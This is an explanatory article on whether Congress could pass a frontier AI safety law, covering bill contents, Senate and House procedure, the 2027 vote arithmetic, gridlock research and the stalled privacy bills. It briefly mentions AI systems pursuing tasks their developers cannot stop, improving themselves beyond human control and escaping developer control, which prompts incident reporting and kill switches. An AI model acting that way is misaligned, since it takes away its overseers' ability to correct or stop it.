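# Can US frontier AI safety legislation avoid the gridlock that stopped the Big Tech bills?

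## How does a bill become US law, and what would a frontier AI safety law contain?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Frontier AI safety legislation requires those companies to test their models for catastrophic risks, report what they find and reduce the risks. As of December 2026, the United States has no federal law of this kind.

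Doubt that Congress will pass a frontier AI safety law comes largely from its record with the technology industry. For years members of both parties have backed bills on data privacy, antitrust and online platforms, and Congress has passed almost none of them. Political scientists call it gridlock when an issue is on the national agenda but no law follows. Yet over the same years Congress passed large laws on semiconductors and quantum research, and a few narrow laws that bind technology companies.

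Supporters of binding AI rules worry about harm to people who never chose to use the product. A model might help a criminal break into a hospital network or a terrorist make a biological weapon, or it might pursue a task in ways its developer did not intend and could not stop. Developers already test for some of these dangers and publish policies on how they will respond, but much of this is voluntary, and a company can loosen its policy when a rival pulls ahead.

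Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that company chief executives and whistleblowers have also warned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors, possibly until people can no longer control them. The article cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74 percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies.

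The 91 percent figure is of limited use to legislators because it doesn't show which guardrails people want. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Critics say a pause would stunt innovation and help China. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan wants a joint committee of both chambers, modeled on the one Congress formed in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert and former Walmart executive, told Newsweek that she saw support in both parties for more modest measures: independent testing, and reporting on companies' safety frameworks and incidents.

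### What a safety law would contain

One example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that only very large training runs exceed, and it put its strictest requirements on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Thresholds like these exempt universities and start-ups.

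Frontier AI safety legislation usually starts with a published safety framework, in which the developer states which catastrophic risks it tests for, what result would count as dangerous and how it would respond. Under the California act, the developer writes this framework itself, and the state can penalize the developer for breaking it. Legislators therefore don't have to draft technical standards that could be out of date within months, but each company decides how strict its promises are. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican representative from Kentucky, has complained more broadly that technology executives write the laws meant to regulate them.

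Independent testing answers part of the objection, since outside evaluators, who may be a government body or private auditors, examine the model and nobody has to trust the developer's results. California's act only required large developers to disclose how far they had used outside evaluators. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

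Incident reporting covers problems that testing misses. A developer must tell a government office, by a deadline, when a model causes serious harm or escapes the developer's control. California set the deadline at 15 days, or 24 hours if people face imminent danger of death or serious injury. Whistleblower protection bars a company from punishing employees who take evidence of danger to the authorities. This protection is especially important in the AI industry because few people outside a developer see its unreleased models.

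Penalties give companies a reason to meet these duties. California capped its fines at $1 million per violation, which is little for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, so public embarrassment may deter violations more than the fine does.

The most intrusive provision is a power to block or shut down a model. A law can require the developer to be able to shut the model down, as SB 1047 would have done, or it can let an agency forbid a release. Newsweek reports that the bills before Congress include proposals for "kill switches". A kill switch works only while the developer controls the computers running the model. Once the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), anyone can keep a copy running.

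Much of the dispute over such bills concerns preemption, a general legal doctrine under which federal law displaces state law on the same matter. A federal floor sets a minimum that states may exceed, while a federal ceiling forbids stricter state rules. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gave developers 72 hours to report an incident. If Congress adopted California's 15-day deadline for the whole country, New York could keep its 72 hours under a floor, but developers there would have the full 15 days under a ceiling. Companies tend to favor a ceiling because one rule costs less to follow than fifty, while states that have already passed strict laws tend to resist it.

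A private right of action lets individuals, and not only government agencies, sue a company that breaks the law. Under the California act, only the state attorney general could seek the fines. Supporters of private suits argue that an agency may lack the staff or the will to enforce a law. Companies answer that such suits invite mass litigation over technical breaches.

### How a bill moves, and who can stop it

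Only a member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill, and they don't need a colleague's consent. The obstacles start with committees. The Speaker of the House, on the advice of the chamber's nonpartisan parliamentarian, refers a bill to every committee with jurisdiction over part of it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). The Senate normally refers a bill only to the committee that handles its main subject. An AI bill that combined consumer protection, private lawsuits and military uses could therefore go to several House committees at once.

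Each committee receives far more bills than it can handle, and its chair, always a member of the majority party, decides which ones it considers. A bill may first get a hearing, where invited witnesses testify on its merits. The decisive meeting is the markup, where members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. The chair can bring a new draft to the markup in place of the sponsor's text. Committees rarely hold a markup unless they expect the bill to pass, so a bill without the chair's support usually dies without a vote that members would have to defend. Whitesides, Beyer and Moran, two House Democrats and a Republican, are now forming an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, but a caucus is a group of like-minded members and cannot send a bill to the full chamber.

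A bill that clears committee joins a list of measures eligible for debate, and many never leave that list. In the House, the majority's leaders choose which bills to bring up. They can bring up a bill under "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote for passage. Otherwise they ask the Rules Committee, where the majority outnumbers the minority nine to four, for a special rule that sets the terms of debate. The House votes on that rule and then on the bill, and each needs only a simple majority. A determined House majority can therefore pass the bills it wants, and the Speaker can keep almost any bill from reaching a vote.

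Senate leaders have far less control. The quickest way to bring up a bill is unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. A senator places a hold by warning their party's leader that they will object. If unanimous consent fails, the majority leader can move to take up the bill, but opponents can filibuster that motion, and later the bill itself, by refusing to let debate end.

The Senate can end debate on a bill through cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion, the Senate votes on it two session days later, and if 60 senators agree, debate may run for at most another 30 hours before a final vote by simple majority. In practice, 41 senators can block a bill that a majority supports (Mesa, 2026, *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*). Even a bill with 60 supporters may take many days of Senate time, and a majority leader with spending bills and nominations waiting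 may decide that it isn't worth the time.

Sponsors look for must-pass bills to attach their proposals to, partly because time is scarce. Congress treats the failure of these bills as unacceptable. The usual examples are government funding bills and the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. No House or Senate rule defines the category; it depends on what members believe would happen if a bill failed. The Senate seldom requires amendments to fit the subject of a bill, so a senator can try to attach an AI proposal to almost any bill. The House does require this, though it can waive the requirement with a special rule.

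The second chamber must then approve the same text, and its committee chairs, its leaders and, in the Senate, a filibustering minority can also stop the bill. Most often the second chamber accepts the first chamber's wording. If it does not, the two can send amendments back and forth or appoint a conference committee, where a majority of each chamber's negotiators must approve a compromise. Both chambers then vote on that compromise without changing it, and senators can filibuster again.

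The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. It becomes law if the president signs it or takes no action while Congress remains in session. Congress can override a veto only with the votes of two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, and it rarely does. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress therefore usually has to accommodate the president's position while it is still writing the bill.

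A bill must complete all these steps within one two-year Congress, which ends on January 3 of an odd-numbered year. Bills that have not become law by then expire (Library of Congress, 2020). To revive one, a sponsor must reintroduce it in the next Congress and start again from committee referral. The current Congress, the 119th, has Republican majorities in both chambers and is in its lame duck session, the weeks after an election when the old members still vote.

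If Congress adjourns for good during the president's ten days to consider a bill, the bill dies unless he signs it, and Congress cannot override him. The Congressional Research Service's *Bill Presentment and the Pocket Veto at the Conclusion of a Congress* (2021) describes this process, called a pocket veto. Under this rule, a bill that reaches President Donald Trump after about December 22, 2026 needs his signature to become law.

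### The votes from January 2027

Democrats won both chambers of the 120th Congress in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. As of December 4, they had won 260 House seats (Lee 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). Republicans have 173. Runoffs on December 12 will decide the last two seats, Louisiana's 5th and 6th districts (Skinner 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*).

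Stevenson (2026) reported in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* that Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, including two independents who caucus with them, and Republicans will hold 44. Trump can veto bills until January 2029. The table assumes that every member votes, that all Democrats vote together and that they win neither Louisiana seat.

| Vote | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
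|---|---|---|---|
| House passage under a special rule | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| House passage under suspension | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Senate cloture | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Senate final passage | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Veto override, House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Veto override, Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

House leaders could lose the votes of 42 of their own members and still pass a bill, so small factions will have much less leverage than they did in recent, narrowly divided Houses. The Senate is harder because cloture requires four Republican votes, plus one more for each Democrat who defects, and several of the new Democratic senators come from Republican-leaning states such as Kansas and Texas.

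The 60-vote rule looks likely to survive. On December 1, Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to end the filibuster. Schumer has refused to commit to a position on it since the election. Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, and Steve Daines, a retiring Republican, have proposed a smaller change that would cut debate after cloture from 30 hours to 12 and let bipartisan bills pass by simple majority. This would help a bipartisan AI bill, but Mesa reports that the proposal needs 67 votes, and its sponsors want to get them before Daines leaves in January.

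Sarah Binder, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution and George Washington University who studies gridlock, told Stevenson that few senators sit near the ideological center, so a bill that has moved far enough to win four Republicans might attract a dozen or more. A dozen would make 68 votes, one more than an override takes. But Republicans who vote for a bill might not vote for it again after a Republican president vetoes it. Casey Burgat, who directs George Washington University's Legislative Affairs program, saw little room for bipartisan legislation of any kind at the moment.

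Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute thought coalitions large enough to override a veto were no longer inconceivable, especially on bills that return power from the president to Congress. A law giving an executive agency new authority over AI developers would not obviously do that. If every Democrat supported it, a frontier AI bill would need four Republicans across Congress with Trump's signature, or 41 to override his veto.

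## What does research say causes gridlock in Congress?

Counting the problems Congress could have addressed but didn't is a better way to measure gridlock than counting failed bills, because members introduce thousands of bills they don't expect to pass. Sarah Binder, a Brookings scholar, built such a measure from the editorial page of the New York Times.

Binder (2014), in *Polarized We Govern?*, describes the method and extends its results to 2012. She lists every legislative issue that the newspaper's unsigned editorials discussed during a two-year Congress. An issue counts as salient if the editors wrote about it at least four times. She then searches news coverage and congressional documents for evidence that Congress and the president acted on each salient issue before that Congress ended. The gridlock score is the share of salient issues on which they did not act, so a Congress that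 acted on 24 of 40 would score 40 percent.

In *Going Nowhere*, a 2000 Brookings article, Binder explained why she counts issues as well as laws. A Congress may pass few laws because its members cannot agree or because it has few issues to decide, and a count of laws alone would be low in either case.

The score rose unevenly between 1947 and 2012. Congress was most productive under Lyndon Johnson in the mid-1960s, when it passed the health, education and civil rights laws of the Great Society. The Congresses of 1999–2000 and 2011–2012 tied for the worst record, each leaving almost three-quarters of its salient issues unresolved.

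The Congress of 2001–2002 left only 34 percent of its salient issues unresolved, largely because of the September 11 attacks. Eight of its 35 salient issues came directly from the attacks, and Congress acted on all eight. It failed to resolve almost half of the other 27. Congress also acted quickly in 2008, when it bailed out Wall Street after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. But a crisis does not always produce a law. After a gunman killed schoolchildren in Newtown, Connecticut, in 2012, Congress deadlocked over proposals to tighten gun laws.

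Binder's scores are generous to Congress because she counts a law as action even if it settles little. For example, she scored a 2012 law as a success even though it renewed federal highway programs for two years instead of the usual six and left their long-term funding unsolved.

The score also depends on how broadly a researcher defines an issue. In *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions*, Loffredo and Yun (2025) had an AI agent follow Binder's steps for the years 2013 to 2024. They do not call the result a replication, partly because the agent searched all New York Times articles, not just editorials. For 2019–2020, it found ten issues and matched six of them to new laws, for a gridlock score of 40 percent. "Tech Regulation and Privacy" was among the six because one bill on the subject was enacted, although Congress passed no general privacy law in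 those years. By that standard, a law that merely ordered a study of frontier AI could count as action on AI safety.

### What makes gridlock worse?

In the Brookings article, Binder estimated how several conditions affected the score from 1951 to 1996, comparing a typical low value of each with a typical high value. Divided government means one party holds the presidency while the other controls at least one chamber. Centrists are legislators whose voting records are closer to the midpoint between the parties than to the middle of their own party.

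| Change | Estimated effect on the gridlock score |
|---|---|
| Unified government becomes divided | +8 points |
| Centrists rise from 19 to 34 percent of members | −10 points |
| Policy distance between House and Senate rises from 0.07 to 0.30 | +13 points |
| Threat of filibusters rises from low to high | +6 points |

The distance between the chambers matters because a compromise that satisfies one may fail in the other. A shortage of centrists makes it harder to assemble the large majorities that the Senate requires. The data cover only 23 Congresses, so the exact figures are less reliable than the direction of each effect.

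When Binder extended the analysis to 2012, polarization and the distance between the chambers still raised gridlock. Divided government had a weaker effect that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), mainly because of the 2003–2004 Congress. Republicans held the presidency and both chambers, yet Congress left 60 percent of salient issues unresolved, compared with an average of 40 percent under unified government since World War II. Democrats used the filibuster against six salient measures, three of which failed.

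From January 2027 the government will again be divided. Democrats will control both chambers, which should make it easier for the House and Senate to agree on a text, though Binder found that differences between the chambers increase gridlock even when one party controls both. The shortage of centrists is probably the larger obstacle for an AI bill that needs Republican senators' votes.

### Does it matter which party is in control?

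The political scientist David Mayhew concluded in *Divided We Govern* (1991) that party control has little effect on how many major laws Congress passes. He listed the landmark laws of each Congress from 1946 to 1990, using the judgments of journalists at the time and of policy specialists looking back, and found about as many under divided government as under unified government (Binder 2015, *The Dysfunctional Congress*). He gave more weight to the public's appetite for government action, the timing of presidential terms and coalitions that cut across left and right.

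Mayhew and Binder disagree partly because Mayhew counts landmark laws, while Binder measures the share of salient issues that Congress leaves unresolved. Suppose two Congresses each resolve 12 salient issues with 12 landmark laws, but one faced 20 issues and the other 30. Mayhew's method would rate them equal, while Binder's would give them gridlock scores of 40 and 60 percent. Mayhew later found that Congress is more likely to enact a president's proposals when the president's party controls it.

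Binder's approach is more relevant to a frontier AI bill because sponsors want to know whether Congress will act on one particular issue. Mayhew's result is still somewhat encouraging for them, since Congress has often passed major laws when the president was from the other party.

In *Non-Party Government*, the political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee examined recorded votes on laws from 1973 to 2016. In every Congress, the House minority party gave new laws an average of more than 71 percent of its votes when the House first passed them. For landmark laws, the average was 66 percent. Minority support did not decline over those four decades, even though the parties moved much further apart.

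More recent laws fit the same pattern. According to the Miller Center's *The Continuing Necessity for Bipartisanship*, more than 80 percent of the laws enacted since 2012 passed with the support of most members of both parties. Among important laws, 64 percent had the support of most of the minority party.

Curry and Lee also tracked 254 policy goals that majority parties set at the start of each Congress from 1985 to 2016. The majority got most of what it wanted on 20 percent of them and nothing on 49 percent. A majority won clearly without help from the minority party on only ten goals, or 4 percent, according to a University of Maryland news release on the research.

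Curry and Lee's voting data cover only bills that became law. They omit bills with sponsors from both parties that never reached a vote, so they don't show how often bipartisan bills succeed. Their findings are compatible with Binder's, because if nearly every law needs support from both parties, many issues on which the parties disagree will end without a law.

In an article for the Niskanen Center, Curry and Lee argued that polarization makes it hard for a majority to win only the few minority-party votes it needs, so bills tend to pass by large bipartisan majorities or fail. They also found that when majorities succeed on their priorities, at least one of the minority's top leaders usually endorses the result. Sponsors of an AI bill might therefore do better to negotiate with Republican leaders than to seek exactly four Republican votes in the Senate.

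Large, united majorities are a partial exception, though Curry and Lee suggest that the Democratic majorities of 2009–2010 may be the only example in the years they studied. In that Congress, landmark laws received on average less than half of the House minority's votes. Democrats also held the presidency then, which they will not in 2027.

### How does the pivotal politics model explain gridlock?

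Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) offers an explanation for Mayhew's finding, using a model that leaves out parties. The model places the president and every legislator on a single line of possible policies, and each prefers whichever option is closer to their own ideal. As Binder explains, a few members then decide the outcome because the rules require more than a simple majority. These members include the senator whose vote completes the 60 needed for cloture and the member whose vote completes the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

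These members are the pivots. If the status quo lies between the pivots on the left and the right, any change makes at least one of them worse off, and that pivot can block it. Krehbiel calls this range the gridlock interval. Congress can change a policy only if the policy lies outside the interval, either because an election has replaced the pivots or because events have moved the status quo.

The model helps explain why winning full control of government often changes so little. Bill Clinton could not pass a large stimulus bill in 1993, and George W. Bush could not privatize Social Security in 2005, because neither could win over the 60th senator, even though their parties controlled both chambers. After Democrats lost their 60-vote Senate majority in early 2010, they had to compromise with Republicans to pass the Dodd–Frank Act, which overhauled financial regulation.

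An invented example shows how the model applies to frontier AI. Policy runs from 0, the status quo, where federal law puts no duties on developers, to 100, where developers need a government license. A bill at 10 might require companies to publish safety frameworks, and one at 24 might also require incident reports and independent testing.

Each actor accepts a bill that is closer to their ideal than the status quo is. When the status quo is 0, an actor accepts bills up to twice their ideal. For example, someone with an ideal of 20 accepts any bill up to 40, because 0 and 40 are both 20 points from their ideal.

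| Actor (invented numbers) | Ideal | Accepts bills up to |
|---|---|---|
| 60th most supportive senator | 20 | 40 |
| 67th most supportive senator | 12 | 24 |
| President | 5 | 10 |

Any bill up to 40 can survive a filibuster, because the 60th senator accepts it and so do the 59 who want stricter rules. The president signs bills up to 10 and vetoes anything stricter. Congress can override the veto of a bill up to 24 if two-thirds of the House agree, because 67 senators prefer such a bill to no law. A bill above 24 fails. The model therefore predicts a modest law rather than deadlock.

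In this example, abolishing the filibuster would change nothing because the veto already limits the bill to 24. The filibuster would matter under a more sympathetic president, such as one with an ideal of 30, who would sign any bill up to 60. The 60th senator would then limit the bill to 40.

The example also suggests that a weak law can make a stronger one harder to pass. Suppose Congress enacts a bill at 10 and its sponsors later seek a stronger one. The 67th senator, whose ideal is 12, now compares each proposal with 10 and rejects anything above 14. The sponsors could have passed a bill at 24 if they hadn't passed the weaker one first.

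The prediction of a modest law depends on the pivots wanting at least some federal duties. If the president and the 67th senator both wanted none, no bill would pass. The prediction also assumes that developers have no duties now, which is questionable because California and New York already regulate them.

### What does the model leave out?

In 2005, Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins argued that the majority party works like a cartel whose leaders keep a bill off the floor if most of the party prefers the status quo, even when the bill has enough votes to pass. As evidence, they counted how often bills pass although most of the majority party votes against them, and showed that majorities can avoid such defeats.

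Leaders could block the modest law in the example. A middle member of the majority party with an ideal of 4 would prefer no law to any bill above 8, so the party's leaders would refuse to bring up a bill at 10, even though the president would sign it and more than 60 senators would vote for it. This obstacle should shrink in January if Democrats want stricter rules than Republicans do, because Democratic leaders will control the agenda in both chambers.

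Democratic leaders might have a different reason to hold a bill back. Krehbiel assumes that members vote for whichever policy they prefer today, but a party may reject an improvement because it expects a better deal later. Binder notes that both parties now have a realistic chance of winning full control at each election, so they have less reason to compromise. Democrats who expect to win the presidency in 2028 might turn down a bill at 10, especially if it would make a stronger law harder to pass. Republicans may also oppose a bill they could live with, to deny the other party a victory.

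A frontier AI bill would involve several disputes at once, but the model accounts for only one. Suppose 15 senators object only to the bill's testing duties, 15 others only to allowing private lawsuits and another 15 only to preempting state law. Each provision has 85 supporters, but only 55 senators support the whole bill, five short of the 60 needed for cloture. Sponsors can sometimes fix this by dropping a provision or by offering a senator something unrelated in return for support, which is easier in a large package.

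The model also ignores limits on floor time, which is especially scarce in the Senate. Curry and Lee found that a majority party typically begins a Congress with about 13 priorities. Leaders may never hold a vote on a bill that would pass, because they prefer to use the time for something their voters care about more. Public attention to an issue can change leaders' priorities. Binder's data offer weak support for this. Congress deadlocked on about 43 percent of the issues that the New York Times raised most often and 54 percent of those that it raised only once.

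### How many AI bills become law?

*From Proposals to Enactment*, a paper by Khan, Rushdi and Akengin for a 2025 workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, covers 150 AI bills introduced in Congress between 2017 and August 2025. It reports that only 4.23 percent of the bills reached a terminal outcome, meaning that Congress either passed or rejected them.

Their own breakdown gives a lower figure, 2.7 percent. Of the 150 bills, three passed and Congress declined one. None of the three that passed concerned AI safety. Another 89 stalled in committee, and 13 reached a chamber's calendar but went no further. The sample includes bills from 2025 that still had more than a year to pass, so the final share could be higher.

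Members of the 118th Congress, which sat from 2023 to the start of 2025, introduced 365 AI-related bills and passed four, or 1.1 percent, according to a separate count. That count dates from fall 2024 and may not include bills that passed in the last weeks of that Congress.

Most bills on other subjects fail too. In the data behind *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (2016), Congress enacted 4.3 percent of House bills and 2.5 percent of Senate bills. Khan and colleagues report that 6.25 percent of all bills reach a terminal outcome. AI bills seem to do somewhat worse than average, but the average includes uncontroversial bills, such as those that name post offices. A low pass rate is therefore weak evidence that Congress is unusually hostile to AI legislation.

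The 118th Congress also passed few bills overall. Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) attributed this to either divided government or Republican infighting, and expected the next Congress to show which. But counts of separate bills miss proposals that become law inside larger ones. Craig Volden, who co-directs the Center for Effective Lawmaking, said in the University of Virginia's *Is Congress Getting Anything Done?* that more than 200 bills became law on their own in that Congress and another 200 did so inside larger packages.

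Combining bills into packages has made laws much longer. The average law was 2.3 pages long in the 1950s, while the 89 laws that the 117th Congress had enacted by March 2022 averaged 29 pages, according to Roll Call (2022). Binder, writing for Good Authority, gave this as one reason not to compare Congresses by the number of laws they pass.

Pass rates also differ from Binder's gridlock score because they count bills rather than issues. If members introduce 20 competing bills on frontier AI and Congress passes one, the pass rate is 5 percent, but the issue would count as resolved under Binder's score. Supporters of AI safety rules need to pass only one bill, or one section of a larger bill.

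Khan, Rushdi and Akengin also studied why AI bills stall. They used a regression to estimate how well each of 12 features of a bill, such as its topic, the chamber where it began and its sponsor's party, predicts its fate. Only the number of sponsors had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.027), and bills with more sponsors were more likely to stall. The researchers suggest that a broad coalition may slow a bill down by prompting more debate.

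This is weak evidence for advising sponsors to recruit fewer cosponsors. Only three bills in the sample passed, too few for the regression to show much about what makes a bill succeed. Testing 12 features also raises the odds that one will look significant by chance. The usual correction would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.004, so the p-value of 0.027 would not be significant unless it was already corrected. Bills can also gain cosponsors while they wait in committee, so a long delay may be the reason a bill has many cosponsors.

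A much larger dataset suggests the opposite. Pereira, Preti and colleagues (2026), in *How coalition size shapes bill cosponsorship in the U.S. Congress*, examined bills from 1973 to 2025 and found that bills with more cosponsors were more likely to pass their chamber, in both the House and the Senate. They do not claim that cosponsors cause bills to pass, since a popular proposal would attract both cosponsors and votes.

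The results also show that a long list of cosponsors can mislead. In the House, coalitions of a few dozen members were the most partisan, while the smallest were the most bipartisan. An AI bill with 40 cosponsors from one party may be further from becoming law than one with four cosponsors from both parties.

Evidence from the states also suggests that support from both parties matters. In *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, Khan, Akengin and colleagues studied 1,419 state AI bills from 2017 to 2026. A bill's chance of reaching a floor vote depended most on whether it went to a specialist committee, and its chance of then becoming law depended most on support across party lines. States enacted AI bills at eight times the federal rate, but most state legislatures have no equivalent of the Senate's 60-vote rule. Because of that rule, a bill in Congress is likely to need the other party's support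 even more.

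## Why has Congress not passed a general privacy law?

Federal law protects some kinds of personal data, including health records, bank records, credit reports and data about children under 13. No federal law covers most of the data that shops, apps and advertisers collect about adults. California passed its own comprehensive privacy law in 2018. By June 2026, 22 states had such laws, according to the news agency IANS in *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026).

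Leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee proposed a national privacy law in 2022, 2024 and 2026. They agreed fairly easily that people should be able to see, correct and delete their data. They have not settled whether the federal law should override state laws, or whether individuals should be able to sue. Kerry (2026), in *Springtime in Washington means it’s time for another round of federal privacy*, calls these "endgame" issues that need political decisions more than technical work, since workable wording has existed for years.

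### What each side wants

Businesses and most Republicans want a federal privacy law that stops states from setting stricter rules, while most Democrats want one that lets states go further. Ten state attorneys general told Congress in 2022 that states need to be able to respond to new technology and business practices.

Democrats have also backed private lawsuits. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues in *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026) that most of these suits would be baseless and that they would discourage companies from offering new products. Republicans also point out that most state privacy laws don't allow such suits.

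A right to sue can also have little effect in practice, because many customer contracts contain arbitration agreements, in which customers agree in advance not to go to court. Democrats and Republicans therefore disagree about whether a privacy law should override those agreements.

The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) compares the 2022 compromise with earlier bills from each party. The table also includes the two later House bills.

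| Bill | Could individuals sue? | What would happen to state privacy laws? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act (Senate Democrats, 2021) | Yes | Only weaker laws displaced |
| Control Our Data Act (House Republican draft, 2021) | No | Displaced |
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act (bipartisan, 2022) | Yes, after a delay and with limits | Displaced, with a long list of exceptions |
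| American Privacy Rights Act (bipartisan, 2024) | Yes, at once but with limits | Displaced, with exceptions |
| SECURE Data Act (House Republicans, 2026) | No | Displaced if they "relate to" the federal law |

The Democratic and Republican bills from 2021 have no common ground on either question. A member who insisted on one party's terms could not vote for the other party's bill. A compromise required each side to give up something it had treated as essential.

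### The 2022 compromise

The chairs and senior minority members of the House and Senate commerce committees, known as the "four corners", began negotiating to end a stalemate of more than two years. Three of the four reached a deal: Frank Pallone, the Democratic chair of the House committee, and two Republicans, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers and Senator Roger Wicker. Republicans accepted private lawsuits, and Democrats accepted a federal ceiling on state privacy rules.

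The bill text that Congress published in December 2022 shows that each side attached conditions to its concession. The law would have taken effect 180 days after enactment, and nobody could have sued until two years after that. People would then have had to notify the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, and their state attorney general, and those officials would have had 60 days to decide whether to join the case. A winning plaintiff could have recovered actual losses and legal costs, but not punitive damages.

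Individuals could sue over only some sections of the bill, and not over its central rule, which limited companies to collecting data they reasonably needed. Companies could also keep sending most disputes to arbitration, except those involving minors, gender-based or partner violence, or physical harm.

The bill would have displaced state laws "covered by" its provisions, with 19 exceptions, including laws on civil rights, medical records and facial recognition. One exception protected Illinois's laws on biometric and genetic data, and another protected Californians' right to sue after a data breach. The bill would also have let California's privacy agency enforce the federal law.

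The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act on July 20, 2022, by 53 votes to 2, with three members not voting (*Roll Call Vote #137*, 2022). The bill won 29 Democratic votes and 24 Republican votes. Every Republican who voted supported it, and it allowed private lawsuits. The two votes against came from California Democrats Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán. No comprehensive privacy bill had advanced so far in either chamber, according to *American Data Privacy and Protection Act heads for US House floor*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists.

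### Why California objected

The federal bill would have replaced much of a privacy law that California's voters had strengthened. In 2020, almost 9.4 million of them approved a ballot measure that created the California Privacy Protection Agency and barred the legislature from weakening the law. In a letter to House leaders, *H.R. 8152, The American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), the agency warned that the bill would nearly eliminate its ability to protect residents under state law, so it was defending its own powers as well as Californians' rights.

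The agency asked for a federal floor and pointed out that federal laws on health, financial and credit data let states go further. But the federal law on children's data overrides state rules that are inconsistent with it.

The agency's director, Ashkan Soltani, also told the Los Angeles Times (*Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California’s tougher protections*, 2022) that Californians would lose the ability to stop companies from using AI to build profiles of them and to delete inferences about themselves, such as a suspected visit to an abortion clinic. The Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade*, which protected abortion rights nationally, less than a month before the committee voted.

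Eshoo proposed an amendment to let states pass stronger privacy laws than the federal one. Pallone opposed it because it would undo the compromise and could cost the bill its Republican support. Five other California Democrats on the committee voted for the bill, although one of them, Doris Matsui, said she would oppose it on the House floor unless it was changed. The state's delegation was divided, but its most powerful member was Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House.

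Governor Gavin Newsom and other state officials lobbied Pelosi. On September 1 she said that the bill did not guarantee the same essential protections as California's law and that she would not hold a vote on it as written, according to IAPP's *Pelosi opposes proposed American Data Privacy and Protection Act, seeks new preemption*. The House never voted on it.

Many privacy experts outside California disputed her reason. In late 2022 Kerry argued in Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation?* that the federal bill was stronger overall. He cited a comparison of 25 features by three advocacy groups, which rated the federal bill stronger on 14, California's law stronger on two and the rest about equal. At least two of the groups favored the federal bill, so the tally isn't neutral, but some of the differences are clear from the texts. California's law, for example,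 let individuals sue only over data breaches.

California's better argument was that its agency could write new rules as technology changed, while a federal limit on state laws would last until Congress acted again. The privacy scholars Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove both thought the federal bill was stronger than California's law, but still preferred to let states go further.

Pelosi's decision doesn't fit the theory that party leaders block bills most of their members dislike, since committee Democrats had backed the bill 29 to 2. Kerry expected it to pass the House if she allowed a vote, and said some influential California members were willing to defy her.

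### Senator Cantwell's part

The bill also had to pass the Senate, where Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, chaired the Commerce Committee. She was the only one of the four negotiators to reject the deal, and as chair she could decline to give the bill a markup. National Law Review's *Moving Closer to Federal Data Privacy Act* reported that she might hold a markup on her own bill instead.

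Cantwell said the House bill had "major enforcement holes". She wanted tighter limits on arbitration, according to IAPP's *Top takeaways from the draft American Privacy Rights Act*. She also wanted a "duty of loyalty" that would bar companies from using people's data in ways that harm them. The House bill's section with that title banned only specific practices.

Kerry thought later amendments had left only small differences between Cantwell and the House, and that a large House majority for the bill would have put pressure on the Senate to act. Because Pelosi refused to hold a vote, Cantwell never had to decide whether to block a bill the House had passed. It is therefore unclear whether the 2022 bill would have failed in the Senate even if Pelosi had allowed a vote.

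### The 2024 bill

After Republicans won the House in the 2022 elections, McMorris Rodgers became chair of the House committee. On April 7, 2024, she and Cantwell released a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act, which met several of Cantwell's earlier objections. The draft would have let individuals sue as soon as the law took effect. They could also have sued despite an arbitration agreement if the case involved a minor or a "substantial privacy harm", such as a financial loss of at least $10,000.

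In return, Cantwell accepted a ceiling on state laws, although her 2021 bill would have let stronger ones stand. The draft no longer protected the Illinois and California laws by name, but people could still claim some of the remedies those laws provided. Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024) reports that supporters praised the draft for settling both disputes. The California agency still wanted a federal floor that states could exceed. The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, complained that the bill displaced too few state laws and allowed any private lawsuits.

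A subcommittee approved the bill on May 23. McMorris Rodgers then removed a section that barred companies from using personal data to discriminate by race, sex or other protected traits, because some Republicans opposed it. A similar section had helped win the support of 48 advocacy groups in 2022. Many groups then withdrew their support, and support among Democrats fell, although Pallone remained a sponsor.

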